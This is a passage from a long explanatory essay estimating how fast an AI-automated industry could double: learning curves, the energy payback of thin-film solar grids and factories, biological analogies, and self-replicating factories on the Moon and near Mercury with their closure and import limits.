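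A tenfold increase in output looks too high. It assumes that AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the best, but in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, AI closes only about a third of the gap between plants. The rest of the gap reflects pricing, location and measurement errors. Ten times the output would also need much more electricity and equipment, unless the workers wasted far less of both. In Binder's model of the transition, utilities take almost five years to grow eightfold, even if machines do all the work and construction takes no time.

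For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. They reach this figure in two ways:

- US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so they would need about two years to produce the value of their own capital. (The note prints billions, evidently by mistake.) Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.
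- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots stretches this to between one and two years, and cheaper engineering and management bring it back to about one.

Their conclusion agrees with Binder's but doesn't independently confirm it, because they credit him and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first method. They are also less certain than the headline figure implies. At the end of the appendix containing these calculations, they put the first doubling times at "a few years".

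The argument that growth would then accelerate comes from learning curves, which describe how a product's cost falls as more of it is made. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories could produce twice as many, and the doubling time would halve. From studies of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably have to double one to five times for the doubling time to halve. They expect doubling times to keep falling until they reach days or weeks, a limit they base on how fast fruit flies and rats can multiply.

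This would greatly shorten the 44 years needed to reach the Sun's output at one doubling a year. The table shows how long the same 44 doublings would take if the first took a year and the doubling time then halved at regular intervals until it reached a lower limit.

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Total if the limit is one month | Total if the limit is one week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 years | 2.7 years |
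| 3 | 8.3 years | 6.4 years |
| 5 | 11.4 years | 10.1 years |

If learning is slow, the early doublings take up most of the time, so the lower limit hardly matters. The pace of learning therefore deserves more scrutiny than the limit, but there is little evidence about it. Davidson and Hadshar use a figure of three doublings for the economy as a whole, but the study behind that figure measured research spending rather than production. The figure would apply to robots only if spending on robot research doubled along with the number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that a single type of equipment that improved more slowly than the others could slow the growth of the whole industry.

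Another reason for doubt is that the maximum growth rate, which Binder calculated from US tables going back to 1947, has fallen by more than half. Manufacturers learned a great deal in those seven decades, but mostly how to replace workers with machines. This raised output per worker but also increased the amount of equipment needed for each unit of output. An automated economy has to copy that equipment to grow, so a product can become cheaper for decades without the economy becoming any better at reproducing itself.

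The same history can also support the case for acceleration. Manufacturers economised on labour because it was expensive. If labour were almost free, they would try to economise on equipment, which they have hardly begun to do. Jones and Tonetti found that the benefit of past automation in the United States came mainly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines that improve quickly. Full automation would extend that benefit to every task.

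Binder estimates that three changes, none requiring new inventions, could together cut industry's doubling time to four to eight months. Robot factories would not need offices, canteens or vehicle cabs. Owners would choose cheap equipment that wore out quickly, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the total for nearly all its life. Factories could also return to older methods that used more labour and fewer machines.

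Some of the inputs are guesses. The AI model Claude supplied the upper estimate of how far designers could cut costs for each type of equipment, without measurements to support it. The saving on offices and other space for people is better supported, and it alone shortens the doubling time to about nine months. Binder does not think existing or past methods could bring the doubling time much below four months, so doubling in weeks would require new technology.

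## What is the shortest doubling time that physics allows?

In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (June 2026), Binder calculates that a solar power grid designed for fast copying could double in about 16 days. The fastest doubling he could justify from existing or past production methods was about four months, so Part 4 looks for a limit in physics instead. Every industrial process uses energy, including building power plants, so an economy can't keep growing faster than its power plants can generate the energy used to build them.

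### How payback time limits growth

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 MJ to make and yields 10 MJ a day. Its energy payback time is ten days. If all its output goes into making more panels, it pays for a tenth of a new panel every day, so the number of panels grows at a rate of 0.1 per day. Any energy spent on other things slows this down. With λ as the growth rate and T as the payback time:

λ ≤ 1/T

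The doubling time is therefore at least 0.693 × T, or about seven days in this example. It is shorter than the payback time because new panels start supplying energy to build others before the old ones have produced as much energy as they took to make.

Utility-scale panels made today take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, but nothing in physics requires a panel to take that much energy to make. One reader of Forethought's research note cited published figures of one to four years and concluded that no solar-powered factory could copy itself in less than a year, which is roughly right only for existing panels.

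### The energy cost of materials

The payback time depends on how much material a power system contains and how much energy each kilogram takes to make. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy per kilogram. Iron ore, for example, is iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes at least an amount of energy known as the Gibbs free energy. This minimum is about 6.6 MJ per kilogram for iron and about 29 MJ per kilogram for aluminium.

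Binder compares this minimum energy with the energy that industry uses for 123 materials. For most of them, the minimum is between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Getting closer to the minimum usually requires more elaborate equipment, which also takes energy to build.

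For some materials, the theoretical minimum is a poor guide to the energy needed in practice. Much copper comes from ores that contain sulphur, and turning the sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than freeing the copper consumes. This puts the minimum below zero. But miners have to dig and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, so producing the metal still takes 37 MJ per kilogram.

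Reaching the physical minimum would cut the energy needed to build a whole solar grid by a factor of three or four. Using less material can save far more, because one design can have layers thousands of times thinner than another, while most materials take broadly similar amounts of energy per kilogram.

### A solar panel that lasts one year

Manufacturers build today's solar panels to survive 25 years outdoors, and most of a panel's mass serves that purpose. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel that lasts only a year has time to generate many times the energy used to make it. Binder therefore designs the panel as a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Machines would unroll it on the ground, like the plastic sheeting farmers lay over fields, and pin it down with steel staples.

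Two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, turn sunlight into electricity. Each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer captures visible light, and the lower layer captures the near-infrared light that passes through the upper one. The rest of the film mostly holds these layers together and keeps out water.

A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 MJ to make. Nearly half of that energy goes into the plastic, about 30% into the moisture barrier, and only 7% into the perovskite.

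A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Binder assumes that the film converts 25% of this to electricity and that dust, heat and other losses reduce the output by a fifth, leaving 40 watts per square metre. At that rate, the film takes about 28 hours to generate the 4.1 MJ per square metre used to make it.

The efficiency is at the top of the range that Binder considers realistic, since the laboratory record for this type of cell is 28%. Nobody yet makes such cells on a large scale, and the design works only if they last a year outdoors. Even at half that efficiency, the film would generate as much energy as it took to make in less than two and a half days.

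### Power lines and batteries

Most factories need power at night, and many would stand far from the solar fields. For a grid with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre line, the energy cost of each watt delivered is:

- 0.15 MJ for panels
- 0.57 MJ for cables, converters and towers
- 0.17 MJ for batteries

The total is 0.90 MJ. One watt takes 900,000 seconds to yield that much energy, so the payback time is 10.4 days. If making every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the payback time would be 3.4 days. A 3,000-kilometre line would raise it from 10.4 days to 28.

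The strength of chemical bonds determines both how much energy a kilogram of battery material can store and how much energy the material takes to make. A battery therefore usually takes several times as much energy to make as it can hold, unless its main ingredient requires almost no energy to produce. Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the iron rust.

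Even these take 3.8 MJ to make for each megajoule they can store, and they waste 45% of the energy that passes through them. Their catalyst has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests, and the design requires it to last a year. The design doesn't depend on this catalyst, though, because simpler ones could replace it and would waste about half the energy.

At 1,000 kilometres, leaving out the batteries would raise the payback time to 12.3 days, because the line would have to carry the midday peak, which takes about two and a half times as much conductor.

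### The energy in the factories

These payback times leave out the energy needed to build the factories. In a slow-growing economy this makes little difference, because a smelter's construction energy is spread over decades of output. It matters more in a fast-growing economy, where most smelters are new. At a growth rate of λ, the average age of the equipment is 1/λ, so at 0.1 per day the average machine has been running for only ten days.

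Binder's example is an aluminium cell, a steel tank in which an electric current separates the metal from its ore. Building the cell takes 2.6 terajoules (TJ), and it then uses 62 TJ a year to make about 810 tonnes of aluminium. After 16 days, which Binder calls the breakeven time, the cell has used as much energy making aluminium as it took to build. If the average cell is 16 days old, counting its construction doubles the energy needed per tonne of aluminium.

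He repeats the calculation for 36 processes. For each one, he multiplies its share of the payback time by its breakeven time and adds up the results to get a total, S. For the 1,000-kilometre grid with batteries, S is 154 when both times are in days. With T₀ as the payback time without factories, the full payback time is T₀ + Sλ. Faster growth makes it longer, because the factories are younger. Setting λ equal to one over the full payback time gives:

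Sλ² + T₀λ = 1

If the payback time without the factories, T₀, is 10.4 days, the growth rate λ is 0.054 per day and the grid doubles every 13 days. Including the factories raises the payback time to nearly 19 days.

Delays slow growth further. Most of the factories would take two or three weeks to build, and the hottest ones up to five, partly because their linings crack if they warm up too quickly. Materials also take time to process. The table shows the results for four designs, all assuming that producing materials takes as much energy as it does today.

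| Design | Payback time without factories | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories beside the panels, no batteries | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Factories beside the panels, with batteries | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, no batteries | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, with batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

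The AI model Claude estimated the materials and building time for each factory, so the individual figures are uncertain. Binder compared the ten most important processes with the corresponding industries today. Relative to what they process, existing factories contain between one and six times as much energy as most of his. Using today's much heavier factories throughout would lengthen the doubling time from 13 days to 32, not counting delays. With a wait of up to 12 days between consecutive steps in the supply chain, all four designs would still double in about a month or less. The conclusion that energy alone permits doubling in weeks is therefore better supported than the figure of 16 days.

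### Why the limit is not a forecast

Binder counts only what it takes to copy the power grid. An economy also has to copy its robots, vehicles and computer chips, and each addition can only slow growth. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow it much, but that complex machinery plausibly would, because making it requires long supply chains and advanced manufacturing. Such machinery is also much harder to analyse from first principles than a power line.

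The grid's silicon power devices account for about 1% of its direct energy requirement, but the factories that make them are the third-largest item in S. These factories take about 151 days to break even, nearly ten times as long as an aluminium cell.

Binder's tables show that a whole economy can grow much more slowly than a limit based on one industry would allow. In an automated economy that burned fossil fuels and used existing equipment, oil and gas extraction would have the longest payback time of any industry, at about 40 days. That limit alone would allow the economy to double every 28 days. The whole economy would take about seven months to double, because every industry also has to supply all the others. If energy were free, doubling would still take about five and a half months.

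In an economy powered by today's solar panels, by contrast, energy is the main obstacle to growth. The power supply, including the panels, takes 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it. That limits growth to 0.64 per year, and the whole economy grows at 0.48 per year. Binder's film would remove most of this obstacle. Unless the other industries also improved, their equipment would then constrain growth, and the economy would double in months rather than weeks.

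Binder expects them to improve within a few doublings, once AI minds far outnumber human ones. That is a reason to expect faster growth, but it doesn't show that chip factories could be copied as quickly as plastic film.

The film could also take industry only part of the way to the Sun's output. Covering all the land on Earth with it would yield about 6 × 10^15 watts, some 300 times present energy use. Reaching that would take about eight doublings, or a little over four months at 16 days each. The other 36 doublings needed to match the Sun's output would have to happen in space. Before the land was covered, at about 100 terawatts (roughly five times present energy use), the film would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Seawater could supply more iodine, and a different absorber might avoid caesium.

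Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes Binder's study as the only public example its writers could think of that combines exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. It defends exploratory engineering with the case of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not. He was right, but no rocket reached space for another 41 years. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples and that the failures might reflect less well on the method.

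Physics allows doubling times shorter than 16 days. A lighter grid could double faster, and better processes would bring the energy needed to produce materials closer to the thermodynamic minimum. At that minimum, the same 1,000-kilometre grid could double in under four days if building the factories took no energy.

### Algae, flies and chickens

Living things copy themselves much faster than any factory. The fastest algae and photosynthetic bacteria double every couple of hours in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar based their limit on animals with brains, because machines that rebuilt an economy would need to behave flexibly. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

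Algae show that sunlight can power very fast copying, and their speed is consistent with Binder's physics. They are thin and use their energy where they capture it, so they need no long power lines. But they can't generate electricity for other uses, carry energy across a continent or hold up a bridge. Davidson and Hadshar raise a similar doubt about flies, which nobody can program and which may be too weak and simple to rebuild an economy.

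Larger and more complex organisms generally take longer to double. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 podcast interview, the host Rob Wiblin suggests that a complex economy might therefore take years rather than months to double. Human populations grow by only about 4% a year even in very good conditions, doubling every 17 years.

Shulman, an independent researcher, agrees that the trend is real but attributes much of it to limited food and the time it takes to learn. Wild animals use most of the energy they get from food to find more food. Chickens bred for meat and given unlimited feed grow far larger than wild adults in six weeks. People also need years to learn adult skills, whereas a trained AI can be copied in full.

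The point about learning is strong, because copying software removes one of the main reasons humans multiply slowly. The chicken example is less convincing, because a six-week-old bird is large but can't yet breed, and its feed came from other people's fields and mills. A self-copying economy has to produce its own inputs, and the energy payback time measures how long that takes.

The same problem undermines a proposal from another reader of Forethought's note, who imagined engineered flies that double every two days and then merge into 10 billion robots of 100 kilograms each. Starting from a gram of flies, this would take 50 doublings, or 100 days. But half the final mass would have to grow in the last two days. If a kilogram of flies contains about 5 MJ, they would need food energy at a rate of at least 1.4 × 10^13 watts, nearly 20 times what humanity eats.

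Epoch AI accepts the flies as proof that physical things can double within days, but calls the comparison "weak evidence" about AI. Doubling times vary so widely, from algae to humans, that anyone can pick a species to support almost any figure.

### What nanotechnology could change

Nanotechnology might combine the growth rate of algae with the abilities of industry. Binder leaves it out of his main estimate because it is speculative, but he argues that most of his limits would still apply. Atomically precise batteries would depend on the same chemical bonds as ordinary ones, and power lines would still lose energy to resistance. A nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would therefore take weeks to double.

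Self-replicating machines that did all their work on the spot could avoid those energy requirements. The thickness of their solar panels would then limit how fast they could double, and Binder says energy requirements alone can't rule out a doubling time of several days. That leaves open whether anyone could build such machines, and whether machines that worked only locally could make everything an economy needs.

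### Collectors near Mercury

A collector orbiting the Sun has no night or clouds. At Earth's distance it would receive nearly seven times the average sunlight at a sunny site on the ground. At Mercury's distance it would receive about 9,000 watts per square metre, or 45 times that average. It would need no batteries for the night, no staples to hold it down in the wind and no barrier against rain.

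But Binder's film would not survive there. A flat sheet that turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity and radiated the rest from both sides would reach about 230°C, well above the melting point of the film's plastics. Ultraviolet light and particles from the Sun would also damage it. The makers would have to use metals, glass or ceramics instead. They would have to produce these from ordinary rock rather than the rich ores that water has concentrated on Earth, so each kilogram could take more energy to produce. The vacuum would make it easier to deposit thin layers, but processes that rely on air or water would need sealed equipment.

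A rough example shows what these changes might do to the payback time. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has designed or tested such a collector:

- The collector weighs 100 grams per square metre, including its frame and wiring.
- Making it takes 200 MJ per kilogram, about five times as much as Binder's film, or 20 MJ per square metre.
- Lifting the material off Mercury adds 1.8 MJ, if half of what leaves the planet is waste.
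- It delivers a fifth of the sunlight as useful power, or 1,800 watts per square metre.

At 1,800 watts, a collector produces the 21.8 MJ needed to make it in about 3.4 hours. If it lasted only a year, it would still produce 2,600 times that energy. If factories took no energy to build and there were no delays, the number of collectors could double every 2.3 hours.

Building the factories would also take energy. In Binder's grid, the average breakeven time is about 15 days. If factories near Mercury had the same breakeven time, his equation would give a doubling time of about 25 hours, eleven times as long as when the factories' energy is ignored. The next table uses the same method as for Mercury but adds delays between using the energy and having a working collector. For simplicity, it applies the same delay to the energy used to build the factories.

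| Delay | Doubling time with free factories | Doubling time with the factories' energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 hours | 25 hours |
| One month | 5.2 days | 6.4 days |
| One year | 42 days | 43 days |

Poor ores would raise the doubling time by a smaller factor than they raised the energy needed to build a collector. If the whole collector took ten times as much energy to build, it would need a day and a half to collect that energy. With a delay of one month and factories that took no energy to build, the doubling time would rise only from 5.2 days to 9.2.

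These figures give another reason to doubt that a swarm could be completed in Bradbury's 11 days. Growing from one square kilometre in that time would require doubling about every five hours. With the collector in this example and no delays, the factories would have to take about seven hours to process as much energy as they contained, compared with 15 days in Binder's grid.

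## Can a factory copy itself away from Earth?

Earth has room for only six to eight of the 44 doublings needed to match the Sun's output. Binder's solar film would cover all the land after about eight doublings. Power from other sources, such as fusion or beams from orbit, would reach a limit sooner because it would heat the planet.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a planet that must shed 1% more heat warms by a quarter of 1%, or about 0.7 K for Earth. Human power use would equal 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth, or 1.7 × 10^15 W, after 6.4 doublings. That is 3.4 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The real warming would probably be larger than 0.7 K, because the feedbacks that amplify warming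 from carbon dioxide would amplify this warming too. Three more doublings would bring it to more than 5 K even without feedbacks.

The rest would have to happen in space, where Binder's input-output tables are a poor guide because they describe factories with air, water, rich ores and thousands of suppliers nearby. Industry on the Moon or Mercury exists only as designs, so there are no such tables for it.

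### What counts as a copy

Copying is easy for a machine if somebody else supplies the parts. John von Neumann, who began the theory of self-reproducing machines in the 1940s, imagined one surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. It would assemble a second machine from them and copy its own instructions into it. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a ten-week study in the summer of 1980, gives an extreme example in which reproduction would be very simple because a robot would only have to push a fuse into another robot.

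Closure matters on the Moon because there is no supply of ready-made parts there. Closure is the share of its own parts that a system can make from local material. Full closure means the factory can make every part of itself, along with every tool needed to make those parts. *Are self replicating machines feasible* identifies near-100% closure of matter, energy and information as the most critical issue for self-replication.

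Each machine added to a factory to make a missing part has parts of its own, which the factory must also make. If a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, r new kinds, the total is 1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …), which equals 1,000/(1 − r) when r is below 1. The total is 5,000 kinds of part if r is 0.8 and 20,000 if r is 0.95. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Industry on Earth makes all its own machines, so a closed set of parts, one that needs no parts from outside, must exist, but nobody knows how small it can be.

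### The main designs

The NASA team proposed landing a 100-tonne seed on the Moon. Robots would pave a circular floor with melted rock, dig up the surrounding soil and carry it to chemical plants. These plants would supply workshops and assembly robots under a roof of solar cells. The seed would be 120 metres across and use 1.7 megawatts (MW). According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the goal was to make all the materials and parts on site, including computer chips.

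The team assumed that the seed would copy itself in one year, partly because earlier work had used similar values. The estimates behind that figure are also loose, since the masses of the subsystems add up to anything from 63 to 146 tonnes. The year is also a working year, which takes two calendar years in the team's growth table, presumably because the Moon's surface is dark half the time. The factories would therefore double every two calendar years.

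Robert Freitas, who worked on the NASA study, had just published a much slower design in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). Its starship would land about 500 tonnes of equipment on a moon of a giant planet. A 443-tonne seed would spend 500 years growing into a 346,000-tonne factory, which would need another 500 years to build a new starship. The seed's mass would grow 780-fold in the first 500 years, or 9.6 doublings, so it would double about every 52 years.

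In 1995 Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt made a third proposal, this one for Earth. Colonies of small robots, called auxons, would cover a desert with solar panels made from its topsoil. Bass, in *Robot, Build Thyself*, imagines them running along ceramic tracks in southern New Mexico. The robots would double in number every three to six months. Freitas and Merkle explain that using only common elements reduces the amount of dirt the colony must process, which saves energy and speeds up growth. But Lackner and Wendt did not list what the robots would contain, so they did not show that the colony could make all its own parts. The colony's furnaces would also run at up to 2,300°C and might leak hydrogen.

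Some designs copy themselves quickly because they copy only part of themselves. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a workshop's plan for a 37-tonne lunar installation that could build another mass driver, chemical plant and machine shop in 90 days. Its chemical plant would produce only 23 tonnes of aluminium, iron and silicon in that time. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a small spacecraft that could replicate 70% of its own mass with current or near-term technology. They concluded that the design would be worthwhile for missions needing more than about a dozen probes.

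In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose starting a lunar industry with machines that can't copy themselves. The first set, weighing about 7.7 tonnes, would make cruder equipment from poor alloys. This equipment would be two and a half times as heavy as the original machines for the same work. Later generations would improve on it, as industry on Earth has since the 1700s, while people on Earth supplied the knowledge and the most complex parts. The lunar industry would make 90% of its electronics in the third generation and all of them in the sixth.

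In their model, landing 12 tonnes over about 20 years leads to 156 tonnes of equipment, and landing 41 tonnes leads to as much as 40,000 tonnes. They then assume that the industry triples every year. At that rate, its energy use would grow from about 10^15 joules a year, in their fifth generation, to the Sun's whole output in 40 years.

| Design | Starting mass | Time to double or copy itself | Closure |
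|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory, 1980 study | 100 tonnes | 1 working year, or 2 calendar years | Complete, as a design goal |
| Starship seed | 443 tonnes | 52 years | Complete, by assumption |
| Lunar workshop installation | 37 tonnes | 90 days | Main machines only |
| Desert machines | About 20 kg | 3 to 6 months | Common elements; full closure not shown |
| Evolving lunar industry | 12 to 41 tonnes landed in all | About 8 months, once self-sufficient | Rises to complete over six generations |

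Size does not explain the differences in replication time. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* places several of these designs near a trend line on which replication time grows with the fourth root of mass. By that rule, the starship seed should take about one and a half times as long as the lunar factory to copy itself, but the book's own figures make it 54 times as long.

A better guide is how fast the machines can produce their own mass. When Metzger and his colleagues wrote their paper, commercial 3D printers produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. A 300-kilogram printer working at 0.1 kilograms an hour for 70% of the time needs about six months to print its own weight (the paper gives three months, which doesn't follow from its inputs). If the parts are two and a half times heavier because the alloys are poor, it needs 15 months. The printer must also print everything else in the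 factory, so each generation might take as long as ten years.

Metzger and colleagues therefore want to print moulds and cast metal parts in them, which they think could raise output to a kilogram an hour. At that rate, making a printer's weight in parts would take only 18 days. A doubling time of months is credible if casting works this fast with lunar metal, but nobody has tried it on the Moon. In their model, the industry also ends up less than a tenth as large if it has solar power 40% of the time instead of 70%.

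### What happens if 4% must come from Earth

Studies from around 1980 estimated that factories in space could make 90 to 96% of what they needed. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. At 4%, a 100-tonne factory would need only 4 tonnes of imports, but the shipments would double each time the number of factories doubled.

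The table shows a hypothetical industry that starts with one 100-tonne factory and doubles every year. It compares importing 4% of each factory's mass with importing 0.01%, or 10 kilograms.

| Doubling | Total mass afterwards | Shipped that year at 4% | Shipped that year at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 200 tonnes | 4 tonnes | 10 kg |
| 10th | 102,000 tonnes | 2,050 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| 20th | 105 million tonnes | 2.1 million tonnes | 5,200 tonnes |
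| 30th | 107 billion tonnes | 2.1 billion tonnes | 5.4 million tonnes |

Kovac (2026), in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, reports Musk's claim that SpaceX's Starship rocket will probably carry 10 million tons a year to orbit eventually. According to Metzger and colleagues, landing a kilogram near the Moon's poles takes about four kilograms in low Earth orbit, so Starship could deliver roughly 2.5 million tonnes a year to the surface. With 4% imports, the industry would need more than that during its 21st doubling.

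From then on growth would be linear, because deliveries of 2.5 million tonnes a year would support at most 62.5 million tonnes of new equipment a year. If collectors also needed 4% of their mass from Earth, even a swarm made of film weighing 8 grams per square metre would take more than five billion years to build.

Better closure postpones the cap, but not by much. With S as the most that Earth can ship in one doubling time, f as the imported share and M as the mass of the seed, the number of doublings before imports run short is about:

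n = 1 + log2(S / fM)

Cutting the imported share tenfold allows only 3.3 more doublings, as does shipping ten times as much. With an imported share of 0.01%, imports would run short in the 29th doubling.

The swarm in the Mercury model has a mass of 1.65 × 10^23 kilograms. If the industry doubled every year, half of that mass would be built in the last year. Earth's 2.5 million tonnes would then make up only about 3 micrograms of every 100 tonnes built. Closure in space therefore has to be practically complete, and even 99.99% is far too low.

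A factory doesn't have to make all of its own parts, though. Metzger and his colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator" because no company or town on Earth makes everything it uses. They expect one laboratory to make chips for the whole Moon and other sites to specialise in other goods. This makes the early stages much easier. But the network still needs every kind of part, and its chip plants must multiply as fast as everything else.

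### Why the last few percent are the hardest

For raw materials, the difficulty can be put into numbers. The NASA team asked how much lunar soil a factory must process to obtain enough of each element for a kilogram of new factory. The amount is:

R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the factory, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the plant extracts, which the team set at 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so a factory that was 60% iron would need about 5 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil. If 1% of the factory were copper, each kilogram of factory would need about 750 kilograms of soil.

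A plant that extracts every useful element from the same soil has to process only enough to supply the scarcest one. The team compared three lists of elements. Copying a factory made of the 84 elements that US industry uses would require processing 2,984 times the factory's mass in soil. The figure was 1,631 times for a list of 28 elements and 45 times for the lunar design, which used only 18. In all three cases, processing between 2 and 14 times the factory's mass was enough for more than 90% closure, so most of the soil was needed only for the last few percent.

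Freitas's starship design doesn't avoid scarce elements, so its factory would have to process 3,860 kilograms of ore every second for 500 years. About two-thirds of that ore would be needed for molybdenum alone, and only about a gram a second for iron. Freitas considered making the scarcest elements from more common ones in fusion reactors, but that would take 2.3 × 10^13 W, slightly more power than humanity now uses.

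Even the lunar factory's modest ratio of 45 tonnes of soil per tonne of factory is demanding. To copy its 100-tonne seed in a year, it would have to process 4,500 tonnes of soil. The SSI workshop relied on earlier research which found that a lunar chemical plant could process at least 40 times its own mass in a year. At that minimum rate, the plant would weigh about 110 tonnes, more than the entire seed. The NASA team allowed 15 to 76 tonnes for the plant, so it would have to work about one and a half to seven times as fast.

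Reagents, the chemicals a plant uses to break down its ore, raise a similar problem. The NASA design dissolves soil in hydrofluoric acid, which contains fluorine and hydrogen. A kilogram of lunar soil holds about 0.17 grams of fluorine and 0.05 grams of hydrogen. The plant depends on imports if it loses more acid than the soil can replace, and it must also build up a stock for its successor. Ice near the Moon's poles would supply hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, but Metzger and colleagues regard it as a limited resource and want to move the centre of industry to the asteroids as soon as possible.

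Chips combine all these difficulties, since making them requires very pure materials, many reagents and extremely precise machines. The NASA team allotted its chip plant 7 tonnes and 20 kilowatts. That now looks very optimistic for modern chips, because the most advanced machines for printing circuits weigh more than 100 tonnes each. A lunar factory could use older and larger circuits, as Metzger and colleagues propose, if its robots could work with less computing power or if Earth supplied their processors for the first few doublings. In their model, launching even the chips becomes too expensive within a few decades.

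### How far AI labour would help

Abundant AI labour would largely solve the problem of controlling the robots. In the lunar model, people on Earth operate the first robots remotely, which is just about possible with a round-trip signal delay of 2.5 seconds. But the number of human operators would have to grow with the industry, and remote operation would fail farther from Earth, since a signal to Mercury takes between about 5 and 12 minutes each way. Metzger and his colleagues expected robots that learn by trial and error around 2030. Their plan for the Moon needs nothing more advanced, so AI able to do nearly all human work would exceed its requirements.

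AI would also help with design. Filling a gap in a list of parts requires a new machine, a substitute material or a simpler product, and each choice creates further gaps. The NASA team found its own procedure for this cumbersome. Millions of AI engineers could search through far more combinations than people could in a summer study, and a long search is well suited to reducing the number of scarce elements. The fall from 2,984 to 45 came from changing the ingredients and required no new way of mining.

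But AI labour can't change the scarcity of copper in lunar soil or make a casting cool instantly. New processes would need trials in vacuum, in dust and at the local gravity, and some failures would appear only after months of running. These tests could run in parallel, so they would delay the first complete factory much more than later copies. AI labour therefore makes full closure much more likely to be possible, but the replication time would still depend on how fast machines can dig, refine and cast.

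### Distance and room

The path between two planets that uses the least fuel is half of an ellipse that touches both their orbits. If r1 and r2 are the sizes of the orbits in units of Earth's distance from the Sun, the trip in years takes:

t = ½ × ((r1 + r2)/2)^1.5

Mercury's average distance from the Sun is 0.387 astronomical units (AU), so the trip from Earth takes about 105 days. From the middle of the asteroid belt, at 2.7 AU, it takes almost a year to reach Mercury's orbit and 15 months to reach Earth's. Suitable departure dates from Earth to Mercury occur about every 116 days.

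Landing on Mercury is harder than reaching it. A spacecraft on this path arrives moving about 9.6 kilometres per second faster than the planet, which has too little atmosphere to slow it down. To land, it would have to shed about 10.5 kilometres per second. With a good hydrogen engine, each tonne landed would need nine or ten tonnes of propellant, before counting tanks and engines. The BepiColombo mission, which left for Mercury in 2018, saves fuel by taking a route of about eight years with repeated flybys of planets.

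A complete seed makes the trip only once, so travel adds months or years to the whole project but doesn't slow later doublings. Imported parts need not slow growth either, because Earth could send them before the factories needed them. Travel does slow growth if material has to cross the solar system before it becomes productive, such as asteroid metal used to build collectors near Mercury. The delay equation from the Mercury model, λ = W(kτ)/τ, gives the slower growth rate.

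| Doubling time without travel | With a 105-day trip | With a one-year trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 months | 19 months |
| 1 month | 2.6 months | 5.1 months |

Distance barely affects a slow-growing industry, but a fast-growing one has to use nearby material. This favours building the swarm from Mercury rather than from the asteroids, even though the asteroids' gravity is so weak that lifting material off them takes almost no energy.

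Factories on a surface can also run out of room to copy themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that once neighbours surround the inner factories, only those at the edge can build copies. The number of factories then grows with the square of time instead of exponentially. The NASA team replied that roads, cables and material sent in from outside could keep the inner factories growing for longer.

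After 31 or 32 doublings, one of the team's seeds would become about three billion, enough to cover the Moon. At 1.7 MW each, they would use about 5 × 10^15 W, slightly less than solar panels could yield on all of Earth's land. The Moon is therefore a useful place to learn and to launch from, but most of the growth would have to take place in orbit around the Sun.

### Plans and demonstrations in 2026

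SpaceX has the most prominent plan. *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (Wall, 2026) reports that Musk told investors on August 4 that the company would land "a lot of tonnage" on the moon and use robots to build factories there. The factories would make Starmind satellites, which are meant to run AI in space, along with their solar panels and radiators. Mass drivers would then launch the satellites from the lunar surface. Musk first described the idea in February, and he gave no details about the robots in August.

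Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that the idea of manufacturing on the Moon is not ludicrous, and pointed to NASA's plan to complete a permanent lunar base with a nuclear reactor by 2032. Escaping the Moon's gravity takes about a 22nd as much energy per kilogram as escaping Earth's, which is a sound reason to launch heavy goods from there but doesn't show that anyone can make them there. SpaceX's plan doesn't require closure, because a factory that assembles satellites from imported chips would be useful even if it never copied itself.

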